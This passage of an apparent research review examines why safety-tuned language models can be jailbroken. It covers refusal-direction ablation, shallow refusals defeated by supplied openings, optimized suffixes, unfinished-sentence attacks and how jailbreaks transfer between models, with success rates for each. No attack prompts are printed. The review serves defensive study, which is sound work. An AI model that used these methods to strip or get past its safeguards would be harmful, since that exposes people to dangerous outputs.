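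The stable rank of the opening words, a rough count of the directions they spread over, depends only on the commonest one. For $N$ refusals, of which $c_k$ begin with word $k$, Labunets proves that it is

$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}.$$

This follows from a table with a row for each refusal and a column for each word, with a 1 where the refusal begins with that word and 0 elsewhere. The stable rank is the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the table's largest singular value, and that square measures how much of the table lies along a single direction. Each row contains one 1, so the sum is $N$. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the square of the largest singular value is the number of 1s in the fullest column.

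If 80 refusals all share one opening, the stable rank is 80/80, or 1. If they are split evenly among 16 openings, it is 80/5, or 16. If 65 share one opening and the other 15 each have their own, it is only 80/65, or about 1.2. A developer who adds a few unusual refusals to a dataset of identical apologies therefore barely raises the stable rank.

The lemma describes the training answers, but the model may not preserve their variety. To test this, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings and calculated the push on each layer of a fixed model. More openings generally raised the stable rank of these pushes. The increase soon levelled off in the last layer, but the stable rank was about twice as high in a middle layer where removing the refusal direction has a strong effect.

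Labunets also measured how the activations move after one small training step. A step towards a refusal moved them along the refusal direction, while a step towards either a harmful answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. These results fit the idea that training on opening words helps build the direction. They also suggest that the direction partly represents being about to start a refusal, since random words have nothing to do with whether a request is harmful.

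### Varied openings and the refusal direction

Ai2 publishes copies of OLMo-2 1B from each stage of tuning, and Labunets used them to find out when the refusal direction begins to work. The copies were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO, and two later versions also trained with reinforcement learning. Labunets tested each copy on 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench, before and after removing its refusal direction.

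The base model rarely refused, and removing the refusal direction made almost no difference. All four tuned copies refused nearly every prompt, and removing the direction reduced their refusals. So in this model, a working refusal direction appears during tuning, much as Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3. Labunets cautions that the base model could have another refusal mechanism that this method misses.

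Removing the direction had much less effect after supervised fine-tuning than after the later stages. Yet the direction barely changed between those stages, and its stable rank stayed similar, so stable rank alone can't determine how easily refusal can be disabled. The copies also differ in their data, loss and length of training, so this comparison can't show which of those made the later models easier to attack.

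The tuning experiment on 40 harmless chemistry questions is better controlled, because only the openings varied. Labunets compared versions with similar refusal rates, so none could look more robust just because it refused more often at the start. The versions with more varied openings lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the direction, and they also had a higher stable rank inside the model. With 40 questions, 16 openings can't be equally common. At least one must occur at least three times, which limits the stable rank of the opening words to 40/3, or about 13.3.

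Labunets also followed two versions throughout training. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points (22 of 40 questions) in the version with eight openings, and by at most 37.5 points (15 of 40) in the version with 16. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 11 points, so this difference alone could be chance, although the other versions show the same trend. The effect of removal also peaked early in training and then shrank, so something besides varied openings also made refusal harder to remove.

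This supports the weak form, but only for one small model under directional ablation. Labunets removed only one direction at a time, and an attacker who removed several might overcome the extra variety. It is unclear whether varied openings also help against written prompts. They might help against the optimized suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, because that suffix weakened the refusal direction, but nobody has shown this.

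### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied how far into an answer safety tuning reaches. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its replies to 96% of 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. The researchers then made the base version, which had no safety tuning, start its replies with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

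In the text used to train a base model, people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfil it, so the model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety tuning can therefore produce refusals by teaching the model only how to open them. The model also tends to continue a cooperative opening, which lets an attacker get around the refusal by supplying one, as in Kwon's experiments.

Qi and colleagues also compared the tuned and base models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Suppose an untuned model has a 0.9 probability of starting to explain how to fold a paper aeroplane and, once it has started, a 0.9 probability of finishing. The probability of a full explanation is then 0.81. If tuning lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of a full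 explanation falls to 0.0009. But if an attacker supplies the start of the explanation, the model still has a 0.9 probability of finishing it.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun to comply. People who write example answers don't usually start answering a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a compliant opening for the training to correct.

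To repair this, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example reply was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless instructions with its original answers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | After the repair |
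|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Resistance to attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer improved most, but this is the weakest evidence about whether the form of refusals matters. A language model treats the answer so far as part of its input, so the new examples covered this kind of input as well as teaching a different kind of refusal. We would therefore expect the same improvement if jailbreaks exploited only inputs that safety tuning did not cover.

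The results on the other attacks are more informative because the training examples contained no suffixes or unusual sampling settings. The model also became more resistant to both, as one would expect if all these attacks exploit the same shallow refusal. However, the suffix search is designed to find text that makes the model begin its answer cooperatively. A model that can recover from such a beginning defeats that search, but a search aimed at the whole answer might do better.

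The repair changed the form of the refusals, but it also added safety examples to a model that had already been through safety tuning. The table compares the repaired model with the original, whereas a fairer control would have been trained on the same 256 requests with ordinary refusals throughout. Another 256 ordinary refusals probably wouldn't have produced changes this large, since Llama 2 had already seen a lot of safety data, but this is a guess.

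Kumar and colleagues' staged training also deepened refusal, without using this kind of example. It lowered the total log probability of the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much as ordinary DPO did.

Models' activations also seem to reflect whether an answer is harmful well after the refusal has failed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the markers that normally introduce the assistant's reply, inserts them partway through an answer, and examines the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart at these markers as the answer gets longer, while activations at the answer's ordinary words give a much weaker signal. The markers are part of the chat format that models learn in tuning. This is consistent with the weak form, in which the model has the information it needs to stop, but tuning has tied the use of that information to the start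 of a reply.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues changed only the loss. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, once with the ordinary loss and once with one that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of a reply. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, while the constrained version raised it only to 4.6%. On a harmless summarization dataset, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 23.4%, compared with 3.2% for the constrained version. Protecting the first few tokens preserved most of the model's refusals, which shows how much this model's safety depended on those tokens. However, retraining a model is a different attack from using a jailbreak prompt.

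### Changing the loss

The choice of loss could cause shallow refusals in the first place. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO has this problem, because its updates on a pair of safe and harmful answers shrink too soon. Let $r_s$ be how many times more likely the safe answer has become since training began, and $r_h$ the same for the harmful answer. The size of each DPO update is proportional to

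$$\frac{r_h^{\beta}}{r_s^{\beta}+r_h^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that they fixed at 0.5.

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the expression equals 0.5. If the harmful answer then becomes 10,000 times less likely while the safe answer stays as likely as before, the expression falls to about 0.01 and training on that pair almost stops. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so DPO can cause this drop by making only the first token of the harmful answer very unlikely.

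Zhao, Cai and colleagues propose a loss with two parts. One keeps rewarding the refusal at full strength, including after the model is given a harmful opening to continue, and the other makes the harmful answer less likely. A weighted version gives more weight to tokens that matter for refusing, such as "cannot". They compare these losses with DPO and with Qi and colleagues' method, supervised training on refusals that follow harmful openings. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

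| Attack | Original model | Supervised | DPO | Two-part loss | Weighted two-part loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 54.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Optimized suffix | 30.7% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| AutoDAN (a search for readable attack text) | 19.8% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Conversation over several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |

DPO did much worse than the other losses against supplied openings, as the argument predicts, but about as well as supervised training against suffixes and AutoDAN. It also wasn't consistently worse on Gemma 2 2B, where multi-turn attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against DPO and 50.5% against supervised training. The argument therefore explains DPO's results against supplied openings well but doesn't identify a general weakness of DPO.

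Conversations remained a problem for nearly every method. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because the refusal training contained no long conversations, a gap in coverage. If they are right, changing the loss helps against attacks that exploit shallow refusal but does little against attacks in a form the training never included.

They also claim that resistance to supplied openings reliably indicates general robustness, but their own results include an exception, a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations behind harmful text. It answered 33.8% of requests with a supplied opening, far more than the models trained with the new losses. But it resisted the other attacks better than any other model they tested, with attack success rates of 4.5% for suffixes, 0% for AutoDAN and 21.3% for conversations. Other researchers had trained that model, so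 the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a model can resist many attacks without resisting supplied openings especially well.

One measurement comes close to supporting the strong form of the claim. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned a refusal a lower probability than the original model did, so by this measure tuning had made it less likely to recover. But DPO also made the harmful text less likely and reduced the attack's success rate from 54.7% to 21.0%.

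*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways to fine-tune models on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and legal reasoning, rather than on refusals. Each model was then tested with five kinds of jailbreak prompt. The paper reports that the methods differ little after a small amount of training, but that supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave models more vulnerable after more training. It recommends ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training, and a method that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

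The averages for Llama 3.1 8B don't support this summary very well. After training on mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with supervised fine-tuning, 9.1% with DPO and 6.8% with ORPO. The penalty method had the highest rate of the six methods, 11.5%. After training on the other three subjects, the rates for all methods were between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. These averages combine short and long training runs, so they could hide differences that appear only in the long ones.

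The data also differed slightly between methods. DPO and ORPO need a bad answer for each prompt, so Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe answers, while supervised fine-tuning used only the good ones. ORPO's advantage on mathematics may therefore come from extra safety examples rather than from its loss. The study is weak evidence that the loss alone determines how exploitable a model becomes.

### Safety data in pretraining

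If refusal is fragile because tuning concentrates it in one place, developers might spread it more widely by teaching safety during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tries this by adding several kinds of safety data to the pretraining of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It measures how often attacks succeed after the model is trained further on school mathematics. On its own, filtering out unsafe text increased this rate, perhaps because a model that has never read about a danger has little basis for learning to handle it. Adding more safety data reduced the rate, and the lowest in the study was 20.0%.

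In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the refusal direction from six versions of this model. One version was pretrained on ordinary data and another only on text rated safe. The rest added rewritten unsafe text, with or without explicit refusals and labels marking harmful material. The researchers tested every version on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after the edit.

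Before the edit, the version trained on safe and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding either labels or explicit refusals to the training data made the edit less effective, and the version trained on everything lost the fewest refusals. The experiment doesn't test Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, because none of their six versions was trained that way.

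The edit itself also has a problem, at least as the paper describes it. The usual method takes the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Agnihotri and colleagues instead describe subtracting each group's own average from its activations, then taking the direction along which the remaining activations vary most. The first step removes the difference between the two averages. If they followed this procedure exactly, they may have removed something other than the refusal direction in some models, which could be why the edit had no effect on Qwen3.

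The versions differ in their pretraining data as well as in how they were taught to refuse, so the prompts weren't held fixed. The results are consistent with a mixture of safety signals being harder to remove than a single one, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that more safety data helps.

### Refusing in the middle of a sentence

The best candidate for the strong form comes from an attempt to stop attacks that use unfinished sentences. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, rewrote 210 harmful questions as sentences that break off where an answer would begin, using nine kinds of phrase to lead into the answer. Models often completed the sentence with harmful content and refused only once it had ended. People tend to finish a sentence before changing the subject, and a model trained on human text has presumably learned the same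 pattern.

The size of the effect depends on the prompt format. When Kim and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 8B Instruct plain text, attacks succeeded 32.9% of the time with complete questions and 57.9% with unfinished ones. In the normal chat format, the success rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.2%. Most of Llama's weakness therefore appears outside the format in which people normally use it, which looks like a gap in what safety tuning covered. For Qwen3 4B, however, the rate rose from 42.4% to 65.5% even in the chat format.

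Kim and colleagues then trained Llama on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, each followed by an abrupt refusal that ignored the grammar of the sentence. The prompts had three kinds of ending, and the model became clearly safer on only one of them. It also improved on one kind that the training left out. The researchers write that it became more vulnerable on most of the other omitted kinds, but in the caption to the same results they call most of the changes marginal. Oddly, the model improved more on complete questions, which the training didn't target.

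When Kim and colleagues tried abrupt refusals on Qwen3 4B, the model refused sooner but produced harmful content more often, and its writing got worse. They attribute this to a mismatch in style, because Qwen3 tends to reinterpret a harmful request in a safe way rather than refuse it outright.

This resembles the strong form on a small scale. The researchers gave a model more safety training, repeated the same attacks and found that some worked better than before. Because the model had already been through safety tuning, the comparison could show that the extra round made it more exploitable, but not that safety tuning as a whole had.

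The paper lacks the controls to support even the smaller claim. Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, so any further training might have produced the extra harmful answers. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, which would show whether small changes are larger than chance. It also doesn't test Qwen3 on the same prompts with refusals in its usual style, so the explanation that the styles clash remains a guess.

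The scoring is another reason for doubt. An automated judge rated the harm in each reply from 0 to 1, and Kim and colleagues counted any score above 0 as a successful attack, even though the judge's instructions describe replies scoring up to 0.2 as having no harmful content. Raising the threshold barely changed the gap between complete and unfinished questions, but they don't report that check for the tuned models. A model whose writing has deteriorated may get more of these low scores without giving an attacker any more help.

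Their last experiment points to a cause that predates safety tuning. They identified neurons that become more active at the punctuation that ends a sentence, and doubled their activation in versions of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. The models then refused immediately more often and gave harmful answers less often, but quadrupling the activation made them produce unrelated text. Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend partly on the ordinary mechanism for ending sentences, which a base model also needs. Training on abrupt refusals teaches the model to override that mechanism, which may be why those refusals generalized so poorly to new kinds of unfinished sentence.

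To find out whether the refusals themselves made Qwen3 worse, researchers could train three copies of it on the same unfinished prompts. One would learn to refuse abruptly, another to redirect the request in Qwen3's usual way, and the third to finish harmless sentences with the same structure. If only the first copy became more harmful than the original, and did so in several runs, the form of the refusals would be the likely cause.

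## Whether a jailbreak carries over to models trained differently

Experiments that change a model's refusals or its safety data usually start from one or two base models. If an attack then works less well, the weakness it exploited could have come from the tuning or from that particular base model. Researchers can find out which by trying the same jailbreaks on models with different training histories, because a weakness should appear wherever its cause is present.

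### What transfer can show

Suppose a developer has two base models and two sets of safety data, one made up of plain questions and the other of play scripts. Tuning each base model on each dataset produces four models. The developer then tries a jailbreak that disguises the request as a letter. If it works on both models tuned on plain questions and on neither of the others, the weakness depends on the safety tuning. If it works only on the two models built from one of the base models, the weakness depends on that base model and is probably inherited from it.

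A jailbreak that works on all four models is harder to interpret. Neither dataset contains letters, so both could leave the same gap. The two base models may also have learned from much the same web text. Or the attack may be strong enough to work on most models, however they were trained.

A jailbreak that works on only one of the four models is weak evidence for either explanation, especially if someone found it by searching against that model. It helps to compare models over thousands of prompts.

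### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Chang and colleagues tuned 150 models that allow this kind of comparison. The models come from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, with each run tuned twice. For every jailbreak prompt, they recorded the share of a model's 20 replies that an automated judge didn't label as refusals. Each model has a profile of about 3,200 of these rates, and the correlation between two profiles measures how much the models break on the same prompts.

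With only 20 replies per prompt, chance alone keeps the correlation below 1, even for two identical models. To correct for this, they first measured how well each model agrees with itself. They correlated the rates from its odd-numbered replies with those from its even-numbered replies, then used a standard formula to estimate the reliability $\rho$ of all 20 from the correlation $r_{\text{half}}$ between the halves:

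$$\rho=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}.$$

The corrected correlation between models $a$ and $b$ is then

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}.$$

Reliability was about 0.945 for the models from the main pretraining dataset. Correcting for this raises the correlation between two copies of one pretraining run from 0.930 to 0.984, and the correlation between models from different runs from 0.767 to 0.811.

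They also checked this correction by tuning twelve of the models a second time with the same examples in the same order, changing only how the work was spread over the processors. The raw correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945, and the correction raised this average to 0.9999. So the method gives a value of about 1 when two models have nearly the same weaknesses.

### Different pretraining runs, same safety tuning

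On average, sharing a pretraining dataset raised the corrected correlation between two models only from 0.779 to 0.811. Sharing the pretraining run as well raised it to 0.984. The correlations ranked in this order in every dataset.

Much of the 0.779 correlation comes from some attacks being stronger than others and some requests being harder to refuse, rather than from the safety tuning that all the models had in common. About 1,200 of the prompts combine one of 91 human-written templates with one of 300 harmful requests. Chang and colleagues could therefore estimate the strength of each template and each request on each model and subtract both, leaving only how the model responds to particular combinations. On that remainder, copies of one run still correlated at 0.946, but different runs on the same data correlated at only 0.421, and runs on different data at 0.365.

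*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that the most effective jailbreaks carried over better than its title might suggest. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked 93% as often on a model from a different training run on the same data, and 92% as often on a model trained on a different dataset. Between different runs on the same data, only about 2 in 1,000 prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other.

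A new pretraining run mostly reorders jailbreaks that work to some degree on all these models, but the reordering is large enough to mislead someone who wants to know which attack is best. The best template on one model was also the best on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for copies of the same run. Each template's score rests on only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of this reordering is noise, but noise affects copies of the same run too. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a second copy of the same run and 25.3% of the time on a model from another run on the same data.

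### What makes two runs differ

Reusing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the pretraining text, did little to make models' vulnerabilities match. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. After tuning, the original and the two repeats agreed at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset and 0.985 for copies of one run. Runs that shared only their starting weights, or only their data order, agreed no better than runs that shared neither.

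Parallel processors add numbers in slightly different orders each time, and the tiny differences this causes grow during training. When a run was repeated with the same seed, its final weights were about 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. Even a developer who recorded every setting couldn't expect a model pretrained again to have the same weak spots.

Further experiments looked for where in the model these differences act. Across twelve models from one dataset, removing a tuned model's own refusal direction raised the average share of plain harmful requests it didn't refuse from 26% to 94%. Removing a direction taken unchanged from another run had almost no effect. But when that direction was first rotated to match how the two models' activations were related, removing it had about 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. With a mismatched rotation,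 the figure was only 4%. The same safety tuning therefore gave models from different runs refusal mechanisms that work in much the same way but lie along different directions.

They then asked whether the runs differ in how strongly each jailbreak triggers this mechanism. For every prompt, they measured the activation along one model's refusal direction and edited another model's activation to the matching value. Editing that single number per prompt closed about half (0.49) of the gap between how closely two different runs agree and how closely two copies of one run agree. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike.

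This is good evidence for a mixed account, in which tuning produces, or at least strengthens, a mechanism that the models share, and accidents of pretraining influence which prompts get past it. The same jailbreak would then fit both inheritance and the weak form of tuning-induced exploitability. However, the edit was made in tuned models from one pretraining dataset, so it can't show how much of the mechanism existed before tuning. The researchers also tried to predict each run's particular weaknesses from measurements of its base model, but the result was too weak to distinguish from zero, so if those weaknesses are inherited, they aren't easy to detect before tuning.

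### How often a model breaks

Two models can have the same ranking of jailbreak prompts, from most to least effective, while one fails twice as often as the other. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in models' average jailbreak success rates to the pretraining dataset, 32% to the run and 19% to the order of the tuning examples. Pretraining data thus seems to affect the overall rate much more than the pattern across prompts.

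These shares are uncertain. With only 25 datasets, the interval for the first share runs from 12% to 70%. The shares also depend on the judge: with a second automated judge, the dataset's share was only 23% and the run's was 49%. For harmless prompts, the run accounted for 72% of the variance in how often models answered, and the dataset for 12%. Both matter, but it is too early to say which matters more.

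The main judge also makes many mistakes. In an audit of 400 replies to jailbreak prompts, it counted 55% as successes, while two of the paper's authors, labelling by hand without seeing its verdicts, counted 30%. Nearly all the errors were refusals that the judge labelled as compliance. Copies of one run often produce nearly identical replies, so the judge could make the same mistake on both, which would make the copies look more alike than they are.

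To check for this, the two authors labelled another 1,200 replies from four models. Sharing a run raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156 under their labels and by 0.203 under the judge's labels for the same replies. The interval for the increase under the authors' labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect appears to be real, but its size is less certain than the results from the full set suggest.

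All these models are also very small by current standards. The gap between copies of one run and different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. These figures show no clear trend, and a billion parameters is too far from the size of the models companies deploy to extrapolate with confidence. Larger tests take a lot of compute. Another group needed about 15,000 GPU-hours for a single pretraining run at seven billion parameters.

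### Exchanging the safety data

Every comparison so far used the same safety data, so none could show what that data contributes. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues tuned the same base models again with different safety data. The original Tülu 3 mixture contains 110,800 safety examples, nearly half of them from the WildJailbreak collection. They replaced the safety examples with an equal number from other public safety datasets, keeping the same number of refusals of harmful prompts. They left the rest of the training unchanged, including the later preference stage.

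This gives the four-way comparison needed for a transfer test. The table shows the corrected correlations for models pretrained on the main dataset. The first two rows use the original safety data.

| What the two models share | All jailbreaks | WildJailbreak prompts | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data only | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
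| Pretraining run only | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

The researchers predicted before the experiment that two models from the same pretraining run would stay more alike than models from different runs, even after a change of safety data. The prediction clearly failed (0.558 against a threshold of 0.811), so they now limit their claim about pretraining runs to models with the same tuning. Sharing a run increased agreement by similar amounts with either safety dataset (0.178 and 0.175), but each figure compares models tuned on the same dataset, so neither measures the effect of changing the safety data.

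The averages combine two kinds of prompt with very different results. On WildJailbreak prompts, sharing safety data raises the correlation by 0.515 over sharing neither, while sharing a run raises it by only 0.051. On human-written templates, sharing safety data adds 0.089 and sharing a run adds 0.137. The researchers decided to separate the two kinds of prompt only after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated, though differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of analysis alone.

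The missing-coverage explanation fits the split well. The original safety data included about 50,000 WildJailbreak examples, and the test prompts come from the same collection's evaluation set. Removing those examples changed which prompts of that style succeeded. But the researchers had already dropped any human-written template with a prompt that closely matched the original training data. If the remaining templates were unfamiliar under both datasets, switching datasets would have had little effect on them.

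By the judge's count, the average success rate fell from 49% to 25% in models that lost the examples most like the test prompts. Under this explanation it should have risen, as the researchers expected. With a 25% average, the WildJailbreak prompts could have succeeded at most about 40% of the time, even if none of the human-written templates still worked. Part of the fall may be judge error, since the judge raised fewer false alarms on the new models. A rough correction from the audits gives about 26% before and 21% after. That estimate is uncertain enough that the rate may not have fallen at all, but it almost certainly didn't rise much.

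One possible reason is that WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests in the same disguises. Training on those teaches a model to answer some disguised prompts, so a model that never saw them may be more inclined to refuse anything in that style. The replacement data may also have been broader or better written. In addition, about 4% of the preference pairs still matched prompts from the removed examples, so the new models kept some of that coverage. It's unclear from the experiment which of these explanations is right.

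If a weakness is inherited from the run, models that share the run should share the weakness even when their safety data differs. The human-written templates show some sign of this. Sharing a run raises agreement by 0.137 when the safety data differs and by 0.210 when it is the same, so about two thirds of the effect remains when the safety data changes. On WildJailbreak prompts, about two fifths remains (0.051 against 0.133). The 0.821 in the table is weaker evidence for inheritance than it looks, because models that shared neither a run nor safety data already agreed at 0.684. Most of that agreement probably reflects templates that are strong or weak on any model of this kind.

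A model's weaknesses also still identified its run after the researchers replaced its safety data. They compared each of twelve models with the new safety data to the 75 runs with the original data. The closest match was the right run every time, but by a small margin, with an average correlation of 0.530 for the right run and 0.501 for the best wrong one. The run still affects each model's pattern of weaknesses, but the new safety data hides most of that effect.

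The weak form of tuning-induced exploitability is harder to judge here because the replacement changed the wording of the safe answers along with the prompts. If the wording had been the main cause, the human-written templates would probably have been affected about as much as the WildJailbreak prompts, and they weren't. But the unchanged preference stage may have kept the form of the refusals similar. The strong form is untested because every model had safety tuning.

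The main comparison covers one pretraining dataset, three runs and one replacement dataset. On two related pretraining datasets, models that shared only a run agreed at 0.553 and 0.578, close to the 0.558 in the table. Other replacement data, especially data with its own WildJailbreak examples, might produce a quite different split.

### Optimized suffixes on differently tuned models

If suffix jailbreaks worked only because safety data contains no meaningless strings, a suffix that defeats one model should defeat most others, since few developers would have trained on such strings. Early work on optimized suffixes reported this kind of transfer, and people came to call the suffixes universal. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested for transfer among 13 open chat models. They optimized 20-token suffixes against 25 harmful requests, three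 times for each source model or group of models, and measured the attack effect on the others, counting negative effects as zero.

Jailbreak suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Those found on Vicuna models often worked on Guanaco 7B and sometimes on another chat model, MPT 7B, but on average had no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B Chat also failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa, even though Meta built both.

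This fits what Arditi and colleagues saw inside one model, where a random suffix left the refusal signal in place and an optimized one suppressed it. The optimized suffix is tailored to the model under attack. This also fits the finding that separately pretrained models have different weak spots. But it doesn't rule out gaps in what safety tuning covered, because two models can both lack safety training on strange suffixes and still respond differently to any particular one.

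Some of the failures aren't evidence about transfer, because a suffix that hardly works on the model it was optimized on can't be expected to work on others. Suffixes optimized directly on Llama 2 13B Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points. Meade and colleagues say that transferable suffixes may exist, but that this search doesn't find them reliably.

Their other main result is that models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack than models whose safety training was based on preferences between answers. The preference-trained models, Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, resisted suffixes well. On the imitation-trained models, the search needed fewer steps, suffixes from other models transferred more often, and most suffixes optimized on them also worked on new kinds of harmful request.

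The models' responses to plain requests did little to predict this. One of the imitating models, trained on Llama 2 7B Chat's replies, gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets. Another, trained on a few hundred safety examples, did so 2.1% of the time. Both models and Llama 2 7B Chat started from the same base model, Llama 2 7B, so pretraining is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. The contrast is therefore some of the better evidence that the weakness depends on tuning.

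But the preference method itself probably isn't what protects a model. The groups also differ in who trained them, for how long and on how much data, and companies put a lot of work into the Llama 2 and Gemma chat models. In the more controlled comparison by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, suffixes succeeded about as often after DPO, a preference method, as after supervised training. The difference between the groups may therefore come mostly from how thorough their safety training was. All 13 models are from 2023 or early 2024, and developers now commonly combine the two methods, as in Tülu 3.

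### Models that represent prompts alike

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found more transfer in a larger comparison of newer models. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 10,329 prompts, made by combining 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten replies to each. An automated judge scored how harmful and helpful each reply was. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten replies, and its success as the highest score.

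They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. They took 10,000 harmless prompts and, in each model, found the 100 others whose activations lay closest to those of each prompt. If $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, their similarity is

$$m=\frac{|G_a\cap G_b|}{|G_a\cup G_b|}.$$

If the models share 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, the union contains 150 and $m$ is 1/3. The measure ignores the direction and scale of the activations, so two models can match even if their internal coordinates differ. It uses no harmful prompts, so refusals have little effect on it.

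The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but no very similar pair had poor transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This result alone can't show whether a shared weakness comes from pretraining or safety tuning, because models that represent text alike often come from one family and share pretraining data, safety data and developers. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models from different families more similar. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to keep it safe. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request.

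In all three pairs of models, the student came to represent prompts more as the teacher did. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, the similarity between their representations rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for suffixes optimized against the student.

The paper concludes that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and don't succeed merely because safety training fails on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment does suggest that which jailbreaks work depends partly on something other than the safety data. If training on harmless answers alone can make a student model's weaknesses more like its teacher's, the two models don't need to share a safety dataset to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

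Part of this result may have a simpler explanation, however. The teacher stays the same throughout the experiment, but the set of jailbreaks that count as strong on the student changes. If training made the student harder to break, only the most powerful jailbreaks would still pass the threshold, and these would be more likely to work on any model. Transfer to the teacher would then rise even if the two models had no flaw in common. Testing the same jailbreaks on a third, unrelated model would help to settle this. If transfer to that model rose just as much, similarity to the teacher wouldn't be the reason.

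The experiments with new suffixes are less open to this objection, but the choice of target reply complicates them. The researchers searched for suffixes that would make the student produce a particular harmful reply, which they had obtained from the student itself after removing its refusal direction. Training probably brought that reply closer to the teacher's style, which may have made the suffixes transfer better.

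Shared representations are also compatible with missing coverage. Suppose two models both represent a play script about paper aeroplanes very differently from a plain question about them. If both learned to refuse only plain questions, both will tend to answer the script, because refusal spreads from the training examples to inputs the models represent similarly. A flaw in the representations might therefore explain why more coverage is needed, rather than being an alternative to the coverage explanation.

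### How many training runs a comparison needs

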